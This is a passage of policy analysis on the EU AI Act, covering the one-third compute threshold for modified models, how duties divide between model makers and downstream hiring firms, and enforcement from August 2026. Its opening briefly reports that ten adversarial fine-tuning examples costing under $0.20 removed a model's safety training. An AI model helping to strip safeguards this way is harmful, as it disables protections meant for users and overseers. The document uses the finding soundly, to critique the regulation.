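The amount of computation used to change a model can be a poor guide to the change's effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which ten adversarial examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, could undo a model's safety training. If someone did the same to the model in the worked example, using ten texts of 500 tokens and five passes, the threshold would be 480 million times the computation they used.

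Fine-tuning can also unintentionally make a model less fair. If the recruiters who assessed the 200,000 applications disliked career gaps, a model trained on their decisions could learn to penalise applicants with such gaps, and the firm would still be far below the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company that removes a model's safeguards could still count as a provider even if it stays below the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Removing safeguards could well change the model's systemic risk significantly. But the European Commission's FAQ states the rule more rigidly: modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically" when they exceed one-third. A company relying on the FAQ would conclude that it was not a provider, so the Commission should make clear which version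 it will enforce.

A threshold based on computation may also encourage companies to choose techniques that avoid it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that, under the rules for high-risk systems, a deployer might similarly steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, to argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. Prompting involves no training, so it uses none of the computation that the one-third rule counts.

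It can also be unclear who made the modification. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for closed models, in which the customer uploads its data and the model maker fine-tunes the model on its own computers without handing over the parameters. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control of the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the maker did, the result is a further stage of its own model, and the maker must keep the documentation up to date, even though the customer may be the only one who knows what is wrong with the data.

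The Canadian firm must still examine its hiring software for bias, however little it fine-tunes the model. The bigger gap concerns companies between the model maker and the firm. Suppose a small developer fine-tunes the model on recruiters' decisions and publishes the result as a "recruitment model". The one-third rule exempts the developer from the documentation duties in Article 53. The Canadian firm may then mistakenly rely on the original maker's documentation, even though the model no longer behaves as described.

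The position changes if the developer has published a system rather than a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law leaves the boundary between the two unclear, so it is also unclear who has the provider's duties. If the recruitment model comes only as a file of parameters, it looks like a model, but if it comes with a standard prompt and a screen that displays rankings, it looks like a high-risk system and the developer looks like its provider.

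*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) suggests better criteria: how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the modifier has adapted it for a high-risk use. The article calls for guidance on this threshold but does not discuss the one-third rule. The second criterion would easily cover the recruitment model. The first is harder to judge, because the developer would have to run tests to find out whether the law applied.

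A lower threshold would also cover many more people. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that those who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, and that their number is likely to grow. Full provider duties would be excessive for a student who publishes a model that writes limericks. A sensible compromise would be to require anyone who publishes a modified model for a high-risk use to describe their changes, the data they used and what they tested.

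### Upstream or downstream?

The case for putting more duties on model makers is that they know how they trained the model, can examine its parameters and can retrain it. One correction can also help every customer, as it does when the Canadian firm corrects its own software. Teichmann adds that companies that profit from a model should bear some of the cost of its risks.

The case for putting the duties downstream is that the model maker often cannot tell what counts as a fault. For example, mentioning a five-year career gap in a CV summary is fine if the reader is a biographer, but in hiring software it could keep a nurse from getting a job. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* likewise doubts that the original developers have the capacity or sector-specific knowledge to adapt their models to many different uses. If they had to prepare for every use, most of the work would be wasted.

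Each argument is strong against the extreme version of the opposing position. The 2021 proposal put all duties downstream, including some that the Canadian firm could not perform. Parliament's Article 28b also kept duties downstream, but it required model makers to predict things they were poorly placed to predict.

Teichmann argues for dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the career-gap case, the maker controls how the model summarises text, but the firm controls the prompt and how the summary affects the ranking. The firm can more easily foresee the harm to nurses, and both companies benefit from the sale. The maker is better able to retrain the model, and the firm to test it on real applications.

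These principles suggest that the firm should test the summaries and report the career-gap problem, and that the maker should investigate it, correct the model if it can, and warn other customers. They do not single out one company as responsible for the problem. This division of work is a more detailed version of the "best placed" rule from the 2020 White Paper.

Teichmann is too hopeful in concluding that nobody can evade responsibility by blaming someone else. Article 53 requires the maker to describe its model, but not to correct bias in it. Unless the model poses systemic risk, the maker can document the bias truthfully, or leave the firm to discover it, and keep selling the model. The firm must then work around the bias or find another model.

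It is also doubtful that the law relaxes the duties of open-source model makers because they have given up control over how others use the model, as Teichmann argues. The makers of the most capable open-source models have just as little control, but they get no exemption. The law fits better with the Commission's explanation that open models support research and innovation and already provide some of the transparency that the documentation is meant to achieve.

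Shared duties are still the best of the three approaches, because neither company can find and fix every problem alone. The Act is right to regulate both, but it entitles the downstream firm to too little information. Teichmann suggests standard contract clauses that would require makers to notify customers of newly discovered risks. Makers of systemic-risk models would also track significant downstream uses so that they could send warnings quickly, as in a product recall. Adding test results and known faults to Annex XII would also help, and would take makers little extra work, since they must already record their test results for the authorities.

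### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the model makers' duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act sets no such fine for suppliers who refuse to make a written agreement, so the Canadian firm has more leverage over the model maker under Article 53 than under Article 25(4).

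Companies that build on a model can also report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of systemic-risk models. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Those priorities are understandable after a series of security incidents at large AI companies, but they are quite different from a hiring firm's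 need for bias tests. A complaint may be the quickest way to bring that need to the AI Office's attention.

The Commission gained these powers 16 months before the rules for high-risk hiring software begin to apply. This timing helps the Canadian firm, because it can demand the model maker's documentation before it has to complete its own. But if the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the maker has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline can also cover versions released since then, because the Commission treats the maker's later development of a model as part of the same model. The firm might then have only four months to complete its own documentation using the maker's.
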